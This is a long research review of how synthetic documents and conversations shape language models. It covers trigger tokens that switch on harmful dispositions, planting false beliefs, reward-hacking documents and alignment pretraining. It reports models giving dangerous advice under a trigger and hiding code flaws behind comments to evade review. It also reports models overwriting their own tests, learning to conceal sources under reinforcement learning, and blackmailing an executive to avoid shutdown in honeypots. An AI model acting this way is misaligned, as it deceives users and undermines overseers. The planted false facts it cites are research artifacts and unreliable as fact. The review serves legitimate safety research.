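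The content of the documents explains only part of the effect. Documents only about rogue AIs or only about malicious users also reduced risky advice, so the lesson generalised to a kind of harm they did not focus on. But documents in which the token made an AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or had no effect on the AI, reduced risky advice too. On average, these documents reduced risky advice by 9 percentage points and broader misalignment by 13.

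Documents that quoted the AI's unsafe answers worked better than documents that only described them, which fits what Baines and colleagues found with worked cases. However, the descriptive documents contained fewer distinct tokens, so training repeated them more often.

Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice more than the documents did. It left a similar amount of broader misalignment and preserved the harmless styles at least as well. The documents did better in one reinforcement learning experiment that rewarded only dangerous advice. Without the token, the main model stayed near zero misalignment in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. When the reward also depended on following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting did better. The model trained on the documents became more misaligned when a question included such instructions, so the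 format had become another trigger.

The method was also hard to reproduce at other sizes. It had no consistent effect on a 30-billion-parameter model. At 550 billion parameters, broader misalignment fell but risky advice hardly changed. O'Brien and colleagues had tuned the method on the 120-billion-parameter model, so better settings might exist for the other two models.

Adding more documents did not reliably help either. In a separate series of runs, 300 million tokens gave the best result, with 26% risky advice and 19% broader misalignment. With 1.8 billion tokens, the rates rose to 38% and 26%. Each document shows unsafe behaviour and restricts it to the conditioning token, and the researchers suggest that with enough repetition the model may learn the behaviour better than the restriction.

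### Prompts that resemble the token

The behaviour was also not confined to the token. O'Brien and colleagues tested the main model with the prompt "You are an AI assistant in X mode", using three ordinary English words for X.

| Model and prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, ordinary prompt | 21% | 17% |
| Main model, "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| Main model, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
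| Main model, "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |
| Comparison model without the documents, ordinary prompt | 49% | 41% |

The word "quarantine" removed nearly all the benefit, even though the documents never used it as an ordinary word. Before the harmful fine-tuning, the model gave no risky advice with any of these prompts, so the words alone did not cause it. The model apparently generalised from the token's meaning, from the similar sentences in its fine-tuning prompts, or both.

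Africa and Holmes tried to prevent such leaks with their token, which users can't type. It consists of two vectors, about 20 kilobytes in total. They trained it on roughly a thousand pairs of answers, in which one answer had the harmful trait and the other did not. The model had to use the token to name, recognise and compare the trait.

After removing the token, they tried to recover the trait with 21 typed prompts, including translations of the English instruction, malicious personas and symbols that looked like the token. On sports and financial advice, none of these raised the danger score more than 0.02 above the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A search that used the model's weights found prompts that restored much of the trait in Gemma and less in OLMo, but it failed on Qwen.

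O'Brien and colleagues' method may have done less well because it put the token inside an English sentence, whereas Africa and Holmes's main method used the token alone. This is likelier than Africa and Holmes's suggestion that the method lacked a step binding the trait to the token during fine-tuning, since O'Brien and colleagues did put the token in the prompts for the harmful conversations. When Africa and Holmes put an untrained token inside an English sentence, Qwen gave dangerous advice in response to the same sentence with a typed substitute for the token (danger score 0.71). The score was 0.12 with a trained token, so training the token helps but may not remove the sentence's influence.

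A hidden token also can't confine a trait that has already spread to the model's default behaviour. Africa and Holmes fine-tuned Qwen on conversations that taught it to agree with users' wrong answers. Without any cue, it later agreed with wrong answers 27.4% of the time after training with the token, 17.7% after training with an English instruction with some clean examples, and 29.8% after training with no inoculation.

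### A switch for a broad disposition

When O'Brien and colleagues put the quarantine token back into the prompt, every model trained on documents about the token became roughly as misaligned as the comparison model did with the same prompt. This included the models whose documents were about harmless topics. The documents had therefore not weakened the harmful lesson, and the later fine-tuning seems to have tied it to the token.

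The token also changed much more than the model's advice. On a personality questionnaire, the main model scored low for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism without the token, and near the maximum with it. Its answers also became less agreeable and less conscientious. So the model still has the broad disposition it learned from the harmful conversations, and the token controls when that disposition appears.

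Tying a disposition to a token can preserve more of what the training examples taught, including the harmful part, than removing the disposition does. Africa and Holmes compared their token with gradient routing, which stores what a model learns from harmful examples in separate parameters and then deletes those parameters. Without any cue, gradient routing left less of the harmful trait than the token did in 11 of 12 comparisons. But the harmful examples also taught a useful habit of including historical background. On sports questions, Gemma kept this habit in 13% of answers after gradient routing and in 89% after training with the token.

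A model's behaviour without the token depends on the default that training has established. O'Brien and colleagues' model learned to act as an ordinary assistant from 200,000 conversations without the token, and it mostly returned to that behaviour when the token was absent. Korbak and colleagues' models had no such default, because almost every sentence in their training data had a tag. The researchers left 1% untagged, which slightly improved the models' general predictions, probably because untagged text had otherwise become unfamiliar.

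A developer who wants candour by default would therefore do better to tag the careless text than the candid text. The model should then stay candid when the tag is missing, unless something in the prompt resembles the careless examples. If the candid text were tagged instead, a model without the tag would have to infer from the prompt whether to be candid.

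## False facts taught through documents

The depth of a post-training change is easiest to test with facts, because researchers can compare a planted falsehood with facts the model learned in pretraining. They have no such standard of comparison for a trait like candour.

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, loosely define believing a fact as behaving consistently with it in a wide range of contexts. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates some of their results, argues that language models have collections of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that can simply be checked. Whether a model appears to believe a fact therefore depends on the choice of tests as well as the training.

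### Writing the documents

SDF starts from a detailed description of an invented world in which the false claim is true. In the cake example, bakers in this world preheat their ovens to 450°F instead of 350°F and use frozen butter. Wang and colleagues then had a language model turn the description into training text:

1. Summarise the description as a list of key facts.
2. For each key fact, think of types of document that might mention it, such as news articles or textbooks.
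3. Turn each type into specific ideas, and write several documents for each idea.
4. Criticise and rewrite every document so that it is more realistic and fits the invented world better.

Wang and colleagues first reported that the rewriting step greatly strengthened belief. In June 2025 they found that the model writing the drafts had not received the description of the invented world, so some drafts contradicted it. After they fixed this bug, rewriting still strengthened belief, but by less.

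Slocum and colleagues added the masked tag and the web pages to stop models from bringing up planted facts where they were irrelevant. For example, a model that had learned a false story about the approval of a drug for motor neurone disease mentioned the story when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy. Models trained with the tag and the web pages still used the planted fact when it was relevant, even though the tag was absent. Unlike the quarantine token, then, the tag did not confine what the model had learned to text containing it.

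### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum and colleagues taught Llama 3.3 70B Instruct 24 false facts, one at a time, in four classes.

| Class | Example of a false fact | Conflict with what the model knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None, because the model has no data on the period |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts news in the training data |
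| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible but fails on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Contradicts basic science |

For each fact, SDF used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens, mixed with 40,000 web pages. Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with prompting and direct editing. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights to replace one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F. AlphaEdit can only handle short, simple statements, so they broke each invented world into single-sentence claims.

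Some of the tests required the model to use the fact without being asked about it. For the cake fact, the model had to program the smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Prompting and SDF did well on such tasks, except with egregious facts, while AlphaEdit did badly. In one case, SDF had taught a model that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked it to improve a trading algorithm and mentioned that traders cluster around certain price levels, the model built the invented theory into its code and cited the fictional researcher behind it.

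Although the documents were all in English, the models gave the planted false answers just as readily in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Prompted models did this too, so prompting would look almost as deep as SDF if we tested only generalisation.

The scoring may make both methods look better than they are. Claude judged whether each answer fitted the false world or the real one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers. A model that had only become unsure about cakes would therefore lose fewer points than it should.

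### Why prompted beliefs collapse

The prompted and SDF models differed once Slocum and colleagues challenged them. In one test, they told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In others, they asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, or had Claude argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while SDF models mostly kept it and, in the debates, often argued back with supporting details from the invented world.

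The likely reason is that the two methods store the claim in different places. A prompted model has the claim in its context but 350°F in its weights, so when told to disregard what it was taught and use common sense, it can discount the prompt and fall back on the true temperature. After SDF, the same instruction leaves the model relying on weights that contain 450°F. A control experiment fits this explanation. A model told to pretend that the false account was true gave the false answers to direct questions, but did poorly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning.

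Longer reasoning also hardly changed the model's belief in planted facts. Slocum and colleagues planted six facts in Qwen3 32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. In one answer, it noted that 350°F is common advice and still chose 450°F. However, Slocum and colleagues point out that developers may not have trained models to question their own beliefs, in which case a future model could do better with the same weights.

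Wang and colleagues taught Claude 3.5 Haiku wrong instructions for dangerous tasks, such as making ricin, and then used a prompt with 400 examples to get past its refusals. The model almost always gave the wrong instructions it had been taught. They also took models with planted facts and fine-tuned them on mathematical reasoning, and belief in the facts did not fall. This was a mild test of whether the facts survive further training, because nothing in the mathematics contradicted them.

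### Why blatant falsehoods stay brittle

SDF worked less well on egregiously false facts. Before any training, Slocum and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions and recorded how much probability it placed on the false options. In most of the later tests, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well SDF worked from fact to fact. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted much less.

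An egregious claim also conflicts with much of what the model has already learned. The inverse-square law is connected to orbits, satellites and many solved problems, and the documents can change only some of these connections. A physics question may trigger the new formula, while a request to criticise a text may trigger the older knowledge that contradicts it. This would explain why the gravity model used the false law in one setting and rejected it in another.

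More varied documents help teach egregious false claims, such as that human reviewers always skip code below a comment telling them to ignore it. With the amount of training held constant, the model gave answers consistent with this claim 80% of the time after training on 40,000 different documents, but only 50% of the time after repeated training on 2,000. For more plausible false claims, the smaller set worked about as well.

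An experiment with the same claim shows that a model can act on something it judges to be false. Wang and colleagues taught a model the claim, then told it in a system prompt to hide security flaws in users' code. The model sometimes placed an "ignore" comment above its code, apparently to avoid review. Yet when they showed it descriptions of a world where the claim was true and one where it was false, and asked which was more likely, it almost always chose the second. Stating the claim in the system prompt also led the model to add the comments, so the behaviour didn't require a belief that the model would maintain when questioned.

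### What truth probes found

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the models represent planted facts as true. They trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones, using activations from 200 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. They then applied it to pairs of statements about the planted facts, and took it as evidence of belief if the probe classified the planted statement (such as "450°F") as true and the correct one ("350°F") as false. The probe did this for most facts outside the egregious class, whether they were planted by SDF or by prompting.

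That result limits what the probe can establish, because prompted facts got much the same reading as facts taught through documents, even though they did not hold up when the model was challenged. A model can evidently represent a claim as true because the context supports it, then abandon it a few sentences later.

A stricter test looked for any difference between planted falsehoods and real knowledge. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and also tested 20 facts they had not planted. They trained a probe to label statements about 59 of the 60 facts as true or false, tested it on statements about the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. If one direction in the activations separated planted falsehoods from truths in general, the probe should find it.

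The probe correctly labelled most of the planted falsehoods as false. Among those taught by SDF, it missed every one about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The model therefore stored its most plausible planted facts in a way that this kind of probe could not distinguish from knowledge.

It is less clear that the model disbelieved the false facts the probe caught. The planted true facts were meant to stop the probe from merely detecting synthetic training text, and without them it caught more of the false ones. But some of the features it relied on respond to hypothetical scenarios, and others to how ordinary a text is. The synthetic documents presented their claims as unexpected, so they used words of surprise far more often than web pages do. The probe may have partly detected this tone.

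### Which features of the documents matter

Slocum and colleagues tested what makes a document effective by starting with poor ones, which contradicted the invented world in places, supported the claim vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude improve one feature at a time. Removing contradictions and stating the claim more directly each strengthened belief substantially. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

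Belief in the false facts was about the same whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. A claim's apparent source does not seem to affect whether a model trained this way believes it, though it would matter to a careful reader. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain.

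The variety of the documents affected how widely models applied the fact. The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of prompts used to generate them. At the lowest setting, every document paraphrased the same description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about the fact as well as the others did, but they applied it much less often in indirect tasks, a difference that a developer would miss by testing only recall.

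The amount of text matters up to a point. Belief usually emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. The size of the weight change mattered less than the amount of training. A rank-1 adapter did much worse than a rank-64 adapter after one pass through the documents, but it planted strong beliefs after ten passes.

### The same facts in conversations

Slocum and colleagues also taught the facts through synthetic conversations, in which a user asks for something and the assistant's answer supports the claim. These conversations produced weaker belief than documents did when the loss covered only the assistant's words, as is usual in chat training, but worked as well as documents when the loss also covered the user's words.

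For facts, then, where the loss is applied seems to matter more than how the text is laid out. Including the user's words in the loss gives the model more tokens to learn from and trains it to predict people who take the claim for granted. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which trains only on assistant replies. They put only the tag in the user's turn and the whole document in the assistant's turn. They report that this planted beliefs more strongly but damaged general abilities more. The stronger beliefs fit the idea that an unusual format makes text harder to predict and so produces larger updates, although the models differed as well as the format.

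These results weaken the case that chat markers keep what a model learns shallow, but they don't refute it. The tests took place in chats, so only the document-trained models had to use the fact in a different format from the one they learned it in, and they did as well as the conversation-trained models. The tests don't show whether the conversation-trained models could use the fact outside chats.

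### Documents labelled as false

Two kinds of warning at the start of the documents weakened the models' belief in egregious false facts but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. In one experiment, every document opened with a statement that it was synthetic and intended to make models believe something false. In another, the opening also summarised the invented world and identified the false parts. The models easily recognised such documents as false when asked about them directly.

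This happens partly because next-token prediction rewards the model for expecting "450" after "preheat the oven to", whether or not the document opens with a warning. The model could learn to expect "450" only in documents with a warning, but training doesn't require it to.

An instruction to pretend had a much larger effect. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations whose system prompt called the account false and told the model to act as though it were true. After they removed the prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. Knowing the claims in advance can't fully explain this, because the earlier warning had also summarized them. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned the account as part of a role, which left its ordinary, truthful persona unchanged. Inoculation prompts may work in a similar way.

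Format mattered here. The same instruction at the top of documents prevented belief in egregious facts and weakened belief on the strictest test, but only the chat version blocked every class of fact. Instructions to play a role are common in conversations, which may make a lesson taught there easier to contain. That would be a reason for a developer teaching a true lesson to prefer documents.

### One model that believes whatever a tag contains

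SDF needs a new training run for every fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe any fact placed in a special tag. They generated about 10,000 false facts and wrote documents about them. They put each document's fact in the tag before the document and masked the tag from the loss. They also included true facts so that the model would not learn to associate the tag with falsehood. Finally, they added ordinary questions with the tag missing, empty or irrelevant.

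They then filled the tag with facts the model had never seen and asked about them. Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or prompt anywhere, including in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original Qwen3 8B, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Beyond the first 100 facts, the rate rose by an average of about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

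The model had learned a general rule about the tag, but the resulting beliefs were weaker than those from SDF. Models trained by SDF on a single fact did better in every class of questions that assumed the true fact. When a user twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted its claim, the original model held its position in 0.6% of conversations across 80 facts, and the new model did so in 47%. This is much better than ordinary prompting, but the claim is still in the context, where the model can attribute it to someone else.

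Events after the knowledge cutoff are among the easiest facts to teach with SDF, because the model knows nothing that contradicts them. They were among the hardest to teach with the tag, because a model with no other knowledge of an event tended to cite the prompt as its source. A larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, acted on the tagged facts about 90% of the time but acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time, so it was mostly following the tag as an instruction.

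### Training against the measure

Sutradhar and Roger next used reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing the prompt. A response earned a reward of 1 if it treated the fact as true and never named the tag or prompt as the source, and 0 otherwise. This raised the belief rate to the level SDF reached on some tests.

But the reward is almost the same as the measure. A model can earn it by believing the fact or by learning not to mention where the fact came from, and the belief rate doesn't distinguish between them. Training had already exploited a similar gap in an early version of the reward, which gave credit for indirect references to the prompt. The share of responses that followed the fact reached 95%, but 78 to 93% of those responses cited the prompt when the question was direct. New questions in the final tests don't solve the problem, because a habit of concealment could carry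 over to them.

They therefore looked for signs of disbelief inside the network with a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an intermediate state is steering the model towards. For the activation $h_l$ at layer $l$, it computes a score for every token:

$$s_l = W\,\operatorname{norm}(J_l h_l)$$

The matrix $J_l$ approximates how a small change at layer $l$ affects the final layer. "Norm" is the model's usual rescaling step, and $W$ is its output layer. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false" and "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table shows the average count at the end of the tag, just after the model has processed the fact.

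| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | False | 0.534 |
| Original model | True | 0.007 |
| SDF on a single fact | The false fact it was taught | 0.006 |
| SDF on a single fact | False facts taught to other models | 0.324 |
| Trained with the tag | False, never seen in training | 0.013 |
| Trained with the tag | True | 0.010 |

By this measure, the new model does not represent tagged falsehoods as false. The reward did not use the lens, so the lens is a more independent check than the belief rate. Fitting a separate lens to each trained model gave the same result.

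Other results make the count of falsity words harder to interpret. With a different set of false statements in the system prompt and no tag, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to just over 0.3 in the trained ones, so training had weakened the signal even without the tag. Before reinforcement learning, the count did not predict which facts the model would defend (correlation 0.03). The model showed almost no internal sign of disbelief, yet gave up about half of its claims under pressure. After reinforcement learning, the correlation was −0.37, meaning the model defended facts less often when the lens found more falsity words.

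In another test, accepting a fact also did little to change behavior. Sutradhar and Roger gave the 27-billion-parameter model a scenario in which an AI agent can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. A tagged statement that the scenario was real had no clear effect. Blackmail rose from 11 to 23 cases in 60 when the agent was instructed in an ordinary system prompt to put results above ethics, but only to 14 when the same goal was stated as a fact in the tag.

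### Damage beyond the planted fact

Teaching a model one false fact can change its judgement about unrelated things. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. The original model gave the invented things an average 0.8% probability of being real. This rose to 34.3% for models trained by SDF on a single false fact and 11.6% for the model trained with the tag. All the models still recognised real things, and their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

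Documents that confidently describe nonexistent things may teach a model to accept whatever is described confidently. A model that has become more credulous in general might defend a planted fact partly for that reason, which complicates the evidence for depth. Standard tests of ability, on which Wang and colleagues found little effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, would not reveal this change.

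Planted facts can also be easier to elicit than ordinary knowledge. When Slocum and colleagues asked models whether they held any surprising beliefs, the models often named the planted one, probably because the documents had a surprised tone. Even with the masked tag and the web pages, their models mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

These side effects matter most for model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) describes the behaviour of several as "fried", meaning too unnatural to represent how such a flaw would appear in a real assistant. Some of these models had hidden loyalties or other concealed traits, and their training began with SDF. Others were personas from Maiya and colleagues' character training, which did not use SDF. Unnatural behaviour can therefore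 arise without SDF, and may come from any intensive training on a narrow subject.

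## Character taught through documents and through conversations

Documents can also make claims about the model being trained on them. Suppose an article reports that Claude often cheats when a computer scores its work, but gives no example. If a model trained on the article then cheats more often, it has learned the behaviour from a description alone. This could happen outside the laboratory too, because the web already contains a lot of fiction and research about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. According to the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, a model trained on such text comes to expect AIs to behave badly, and so behaves badly itself when it acts as an AI.

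### Documents that describe cheating

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested whether describing a behaviour is enough to teach it. For the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote documents about two invented worlds. In one, Claude wants to maximise its reward and often exploits flaws in how its work is scored. In the other, Claude tries to do what users intend and never cheats. Both sets of documents discussed reward hacking about equally often, and neither demonstrated it.

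They continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other, using about 150 million tokens for the first world and 92 million for the second. Then they gave the models tasks that included a temptation. In one task, the models had to write a persuasive review of a phone based on its specifications, and exaggerating the phone's features counted as a hack.

Haiku, a small Claude model, hacked 4.1% of the tasks before training on the documents, 7.2% after training on those about a cheating Claude, and 2.9% after training on those about an honest Claude. For the largest model in a separate series, the rates were 4.7%, 9.1% and 3.5%. Two smaller models in that series responded to only one of the two sets of documents. The scoring was also loose, since some criteria, such as whether a text used pretentious language, could flag a well-meaning model.

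The models learned motives as well as behaviour. The largest model initially reasoned about maximising reward in 0.5% of its private notes, which rose to 7.3% after training on the documents about cheating. The figure also rose, to 2.2%, after training on the documents about honesty. Some of the honesty documents argued that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward, and the model apparently learned to care about reward as well as to behave well.

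More realistic post-training removed most of the harm. The Haiku model had been taught that Claude cheats, and after training that rewarded only the format of its answers, it tried to overwrite the tests for its own code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the untreated model. Fine-tuning on conversations, or reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers, reduced this to about zero. Milder effects sometimes lasted, more often after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because fine-tuning trains the model on outside examples, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers.

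A further experiment suggests that the effects of training on documents could persist even after later training hides them. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations until they showed very little interest in reward, then trained them in a toy environment that rewarded hacking. All the models learned to hack, but those first trained on documents about Claude cheating reasoned about reward much more often afterwards.

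### One per cent of the pretraining data

Hu and colleagues concentrated their documents at the end of pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. In two of the models, synthetic documents made up about 1% of the total.

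The documents were written as news articles, lectures, film plots and research papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses well in the positive documents and badly in the negative ones, and the text explains why it rejected the alternative. These documents therefore narrate the behaviour, whereas the documents used by Hu and colleagues only discussed it.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. Tice and colleagues wrote thousands of documents for each of the 2,671 questions drawn from articles, and none for the other 1,503, which were drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option before any chat training.

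| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text and negative documents | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text and positive documents | 9% | 6% |

The positive documents reduced the odds of a misaligned choice on the article questions by a factor of about eight, while the negative documents raised them by a factor of only about 1.3. The web may already contain so much text about bad AIs that another 1% adds little. The negative documents had no effect on the textbook questions, so they taught the model about particular situations rather than a general tendency.

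The second row of the table is the best evidence that ordinary web text makes models worse, but the cause of that result is less clear than it looks. The filter replaced 9.3% of the pretraining documents, so it removed neutral and favourable accounts of AI along with the hostile ones. A model trained on little text about AI may not infer why deceiving its developers would be useful.

The positive result generalised to situations that the documents did not cover, but Claude Opus 4.5 wrote every question as a choice between one decent option and one self-serving option. A model could do well by learning that an AI in such a dilemma picks the decent option, and still act differently when the options aren't spelled out.

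### What survived chat training

Tice and colleagues then post-trained every model on the same 2.15 million conversations, followed by direct preference optimisation on the same 270,000 pairs of answers. When instructed in the system prompt to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained with positive documents chose the misaligned option on 9% of the article questions, and the model trained on ordinary text did so on 34%, so the odds of a misaligned choice still differed by a factor of about five.

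This is good evidence that what a model learns from documents can survive a large amount of chat training. But the safety examples in that chat training mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests from users, while the test was about deception and power-seeking by the AI. The model trained on positive documents became slightly worse during post-training, which Tice and colleagues attribute to this mismatch. A developer who trained directly against deception might close much of the gap without documents.

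The model with negative documents was the most misaligned before post-training, but afterwards it unexpectedly chose the misaligned option less often than the model with ordinary text, with or without the system prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can target bad behaviour more easily when the model represents it clearly. If so, bad examples early in training could be useful, as they were for the models that learned to tag harmful text. The result could also be due to chance, because pretraining was too expensive to run more than once per condition. Some models that received the negative documents only near the end of training stayed more misaligned after post-training, so the result does not hold in general.

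The positive documents also worked when they came late in training. One model received 500 million tokens of them in the final 1% of its training, about a tenth of what another model received throughout. After post-training, the first model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time and the second 13.2%. Early exposure is therefore not essential, at least in a model this small. In a forum discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, a reader asked for a stricter comparison, in which an ordinary pretrained model would receive the same number of documents after pretraining, then go through post-training and further fine-tuning.

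Training on the documents lowered the models' scores on seven tests of general ability by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points. It also did not prevent emergent misalignment when Tice and colleagues later fine-tuned models on narrowly harmful data.

### The same documents in a reasoning model

OpenAI repeated the experiment on a larger model with more demanding tests. It took a pretrained model the size of its reasoning model o4-mini and trained copies on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' positive or negative documents. A third copy was trained on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training that could hide or strengthen the documents' effect.

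On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked as expected, but all scored much higher for alignment than the small models had, and the gaps between them were smaller. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions.

The order did not hold in conversation. The seven chat tests included real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to draw out deception, and a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. On five of the seven, positive and negative documents led to similar scores. The model trained on positive documents did better on blackmail, while the one trained on negative documents did better on difficult dilemmas about human well-being. In tests where the models acted as agents, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the three averages did not differ significantly.

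Both models trained on documents did at least as well on every chat test as the model trained without them. OpenAI's researchers suggest that any text about alignment, good or bad, makes alignment more salient to a model, which then learns desirable behaviour more efficiently from reinforcement learning. This resembles the explanation for Tice and colleagues' anomaly. The result is a problem for the self-fulfilling hypothesis, which predicts that stories about bad AIs should make a model worse.

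The researchers note that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but Tice and colleagues got a large effect from 500 million, so the amount alone probably doesn't explain the result. The larger model had also presumably learned more from its other training, and its tests differed much more from the documents. Tice and colleagues didn't run tests of this kind, which a 6.9-billion-parameter model could not have handled, so the two studies agree where they overlap.

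### A constitution and stories

Anthropic's results are more favourable. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants, and on fiction about admirable AIs, then gave them a small amount of general chat training. They measured behaviour in "honeypots", scenarios designed to elicit serious misconduct such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. With a large, carefully built set of documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

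The documents did not describe the test scenarios. Some of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and narrated its thoughts. Adding about 12,000 of these stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents reduced misbehaviour in the honeypots by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

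In the experiments, models that recalled their constitution better also tended to blackmail less. A model could in principle learn to recite its constitution without following it, but this correlation suggests that knowledge and behavior improved together. However, larger sets of documents could have improved each separately.

Anthropic then ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had been trained on the constitution documents. Those three kept their advantage throughout the run, although the fourth improved too. This appears to contradict OpenAI's finding, but the two groups rewarded different things. Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, while OpenAI rewarded correct answers to technical problems, which gave the model no practice in what the documents taught. The documents also differed, since a constitution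 explains a whole character and the reasons for it, while each of Tice and colleagues' documents concerns a single dilemma.

The models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, which suggests that the change was incomplete. The gap persisted after fine-tuning on high-quality answers and also appeared in Claude Opus 4.5. In terms of the mixture model, documents about Claude may improve the character called Claude without making the model always adopt that character.

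### Documents and conversations compared

None of these results shows that documents taught the character better than conversations would have. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with their matched sets of documents and conversations. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it. Their advantage was small on open-ended questions about values, which depend more on behaviour.

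Kutasov and colleagues' conversations worked very well when used to teach something other than facts. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resists temptations much like those in the honeypots. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they generated the answers with a system prompt that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed the prompt before training, the rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of such examples, about 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

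Kutasov and colleagues matched that last result with 3 million tokens of ordinary conversations in which a user describes a difficult ethical situation and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The assistant has no tools and faces no temptation in these conversations, so the model had to generalise from advising a person to acting alone. The resulting model also did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. When they left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, misbehaviour rose to 19%. Within this one format, then, the quality of the answers determined whether training had almost no effect or succeeded almost completely.

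Chat training evidently does not have to be shallow. Replies that explain why an action is wrong can teach principles, as documents can, and the poorer results came from replies that mostly showed the right action. Much of the apparent difference between formats may therefore come from whether the training data explains a behaviour or only demonstrates it.

### Compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh report the largest gap in favour of documents, but their document-trained model was also trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the model trained on question-and-answer pairs. That difference alone could explain the gap. The table shows both models' scores for reasoning about animal welfare, before and after training on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

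| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The first 2,500 examples removed most of the lead. The remaining difference was still statistically significant at that point, but not after 5,000 examples. The second model's score rose throughout, and the first model's rose between the last two tests, even though none of the new examples concerned animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the layout of the examples caused these increases. In another experiment, general instruction data alone raised a base model's score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%. The test therefore partly measures how well a model answers questions, so the final tie doesn't show whether both models kept some compassion or neither did.

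Brazilek and Tidmarsh's paper describes these results in different ways. The abstract, which fits the numbers best, says that the advantage disappears after 5,000 samples. The list of contributions says that the increases survive conventional fine-tuning, and the conclusion calls documents more robust than instruction tuning. *Document tuning instills durable animal compassion in LLMs*, a forum post about the work, goes further and describes the question-and-answer method as equivalent, and its summary doesn't mention the difference in tokens.

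Other parts of the study support a modest case for documents. Although the training texts never mentioned humans, the model also became more compassionate towards people than a control model trained on texts about urban density, and this difference persisted through instruction tuning. Documents describing AI assistants as naturally caring about animals also worked better than documents that praised animal welfare without mentioning AI. This is expected if training selects among characters, because only the first kind of document describes the assistant.

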